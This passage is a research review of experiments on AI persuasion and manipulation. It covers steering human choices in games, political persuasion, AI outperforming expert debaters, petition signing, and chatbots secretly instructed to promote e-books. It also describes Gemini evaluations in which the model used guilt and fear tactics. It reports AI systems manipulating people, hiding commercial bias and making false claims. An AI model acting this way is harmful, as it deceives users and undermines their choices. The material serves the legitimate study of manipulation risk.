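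Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested steering with feedback on a small scale. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple game, trained a second system to steer the imitation, and then tried that system on 157 people. Each person chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices paid a cent. The system decided when each square would pay and could use the person's earlier choices to do so, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to each square. People chose the square it promoted 70% of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50%.

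In another task, people had to press a key when they saw most symbols and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system had no feedback, so it had to set the order of the symbols in advance. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The two tasks are too different to show how much of the larger effect came from feedback.

The study also shows that steering benefits from an accurate model of how people usually react, even if that model gives only probabilities. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one system to steer a standard learning formula and another to steer a model that imitated people. When they tested both on the imitation, the first succeeded only 58% of the time and the second 76%. The experiments used games for pennies in which the system controlled every reward, a degree of control nobody has in ordinary life.

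Researchers have begun to train language models in a similar way. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had small models argue court cases before simulated judges. Models that had practised on judges with various biases changed beliefs by 2.5–12% more than those that had practised only on perfectly rational judges. But the final audience was another language model, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to people.

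### What knowing the person adds

If manipulation depended on forecasting individuals, information about the individual should make a persuader much more effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the conversations moved people about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

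Personalisation added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried giving the models each person's initial view and their reasons for it, and training models on this information plus facts such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Differences between models mattered much more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

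This is strong evidence against the idea that current persuasion works by knowing people intimately, but it doesn't show that intimate knowledge would be useless. The models received at most a short profile, not ten years of messages. Every model, including the versions without a profile, could also learn about the person during the conversation and respond to objections. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written in advance. That advantage may have come partly from feedback and partly from saying more.

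### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently it was unclear whether AI could persuade better than skilled people. In 2024 Anthropic found that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, were about as persuasive as those written by humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

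Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI a harder test by comparing it with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed a British policy by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Another group was made up of professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives the average shift in participants' views on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

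| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after further coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, had no statistically clear effect. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. More than half of the opponents who talked to an AI still did not change sides.

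### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, because people can agree with a cause and do nothing for it. Talking to an AI about the cause raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

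The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and method, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as about 0.5 in either direction, but a second experiment with eight methods also found little connection. One reason may be that the AI affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An AI can therefore steer people by getting them to act on views they already hold.

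The contest with human experts had a similar result when the goal was to raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Commercial choices may be even easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive, having randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. When a search page ranked these books near the top, 22% of people chose one, compared with 61% when a chatbot had instructions to promote them. Fewer than a quarter of the people who chose a promoted book with the chatbot noticed any bias.

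People gave up very little in all these experiments. Only 30–39% of the readers preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar instead, so most of them didn't care much which book they had chosen. In terms of the earlier calculation, they were close to 50%, where a push has the most effect. Signing a petition or giving 21p is also a much smaller decision than moving to another city. None of these experiments shows that an AI could make someone give up a lot when they had good reason to refuse.

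The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the expert contest again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation can therefore influence an election held the next day but has little influence on one held a year later. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

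### Informing and manipulating

Much of the models' persuasion looks more like informing people than manipulating them. In the 2025 experiments, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and a fact-checking system rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

But the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training made more false claims, about 30% compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have been what made them persuasive, because a model became no more convincing when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to invent information. Listeners may not notice when an AI makes false claims. In the contest with human experts, people's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

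Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly in its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some read one-sided information cards about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden aim. In half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as making people feel guilty or afraid.

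In the policy conversations, these instructions raised the share of the model's replies containing manipulative tactics from 9% to 30%. In most comparisons, the instructions didn't make the model significantly more successful. Some tactics were associated with more change in people's beliefs and others with less. Counting manipulative remarks is therefore a poor measure of a model's influence, and a model that makes few of them may still be very persuasive.

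The results also varied by topic. Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments, where it also made people more willing to stake their own bonus. On supplements, it changed some beliefs but had no clear effect on what people did, which may be partly because the supplement cards were unusually convincing. People in India responded differently from people in the other two countries on most measures, so a forecast of how well a message works in one country may be wrong in another.

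Developers treat this as a risk to monitor. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. The threshold is meant to identify models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm.

### Who is harder to steer

Unpredictability still protects people in some situations, most clearly when a plan needs one particular person to do one particular thing, with no second chance. A message that adds three percentage points to Nadia's chance of accepting does little to help an employer who must have her. She is less safe if the employer can approach her repeatedly. Suppose she is set on refusing, but each approach has an independent 3% chance of changing her mind. The chance that at least one of 23 approaches works is about 50%.

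Unpredictability can also protect individual employees quite well while hardly protecting their company, if a manipulator needs to persuade only one of them and it doesn't matter which. A thief who needs a password from one particular employee, and has a 1% chance of talking her into giving it to him, will almost certainly fail. If any of 1,000 employees could give him the password and he tries them all with the same 1% chance each time, he will almost certainly succeed, because the chance that they all refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 0.01%.

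Consulting other people makes people harder to steer for the same reason that long chains fail. If two people must agree on a decision, and a persuader has a 30% chance of winning over each of them, he has only a 9% chance of winning over both, provided they judge independently. If both ask the same biased chatbot for advice, his chance of winning over both could be close to 30%.

People can also avoid or end these conversations. Participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and the discussions with experts and AIs typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with an AI in their free time. Being able to leave protects people less from a chatbot they already use for shopping or company, because they come back to it by choice.

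Knowing about the steering seems to protect people less than being able to leave. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55% still chose a promoted book, down from 61%. That drop was too small to rule out chance. Telling participants the whole truth afterwards lowered the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar by only about five points.

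### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

A superhuman system might persuade people far better than today's models do, or only slightly better. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion could be fairly low. If chaos rules out testing messages on a simulated person, the best way to predict how people will react may be to use rules of thumb, like those people use when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. A superintelligence might have better rules than humans do, but it would still rely on general tendencies.

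AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective brainwashing that people have ever carried out to see how far a person can be steered, but it had not yet done so. That would be useful, but it can only show how far humans have got. If brainwashing usually failed despite great effort and total control over the victim, that would be some evidence that the limit is low. If it often worked, the limit would have to be at least that high.

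Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay think an AI could be much better than humans at manipulating people. One says people are already easy to manipulate and many ordinary humans are good at it. Another imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, all cooperating and thinking at a hundred times human speed. It could do far more than any human group without being omniscient. On this view, a persuader doesn't need to predict people perfectly if it can prepare better, respond faster and talk to everyone at once.

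AI has already beaten the best persuaders the researchers could recruit, so there is some room above human skill. But the advantage seems to have come from how much the AI wrote and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. This fits AI Impacts' view that a detailed model of the individual is not the way to reach the ceiling on persuasion, and the commenters' view that speed alone can be a great advantage.

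Adding more claims can't keep making an AI more persuasive indefinitely, because people have to read what it writes. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. The researchers found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the claims caused the change and the pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would require tripling the number again, to about 115. At the same number of words per claim, that would be nearly 6,000 words, which most people would need more than 20 minutes to read.

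Larger models may not raise the limit quickly either. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, doubling a 13-point effect would take about eight tenfold increases. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that better training could increase persuasion faster. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive features they tested would produce an effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. They also mention theories that place firm psychological limits on persuasion, but their experiments did not reach a point where effects stopped growing.

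Repeating the test at human speed with each new generation of models would help settle the dispute. If models writing 55 words every minute and a half began to beat the best debaters by a growing margin, there would be room for greater skill, not only for more words. If they kept tying with the debaters while improving at everything else, a low ceiling would look more likely.

Researchers could also test personalisation by giving a model years of a volunteer's messages and measuring how much more persuasive it became. A gain of half a point would suggest that rules of thumb already work nearly as well as knowing the person, while a gain of ten points would count heavily against AI Impacts' position. The commenters' case would also be much stronger if an AI could change decisions with as much at stake as Nadia's, and if people still stood by the new decisions months after they stopped talking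 to it.
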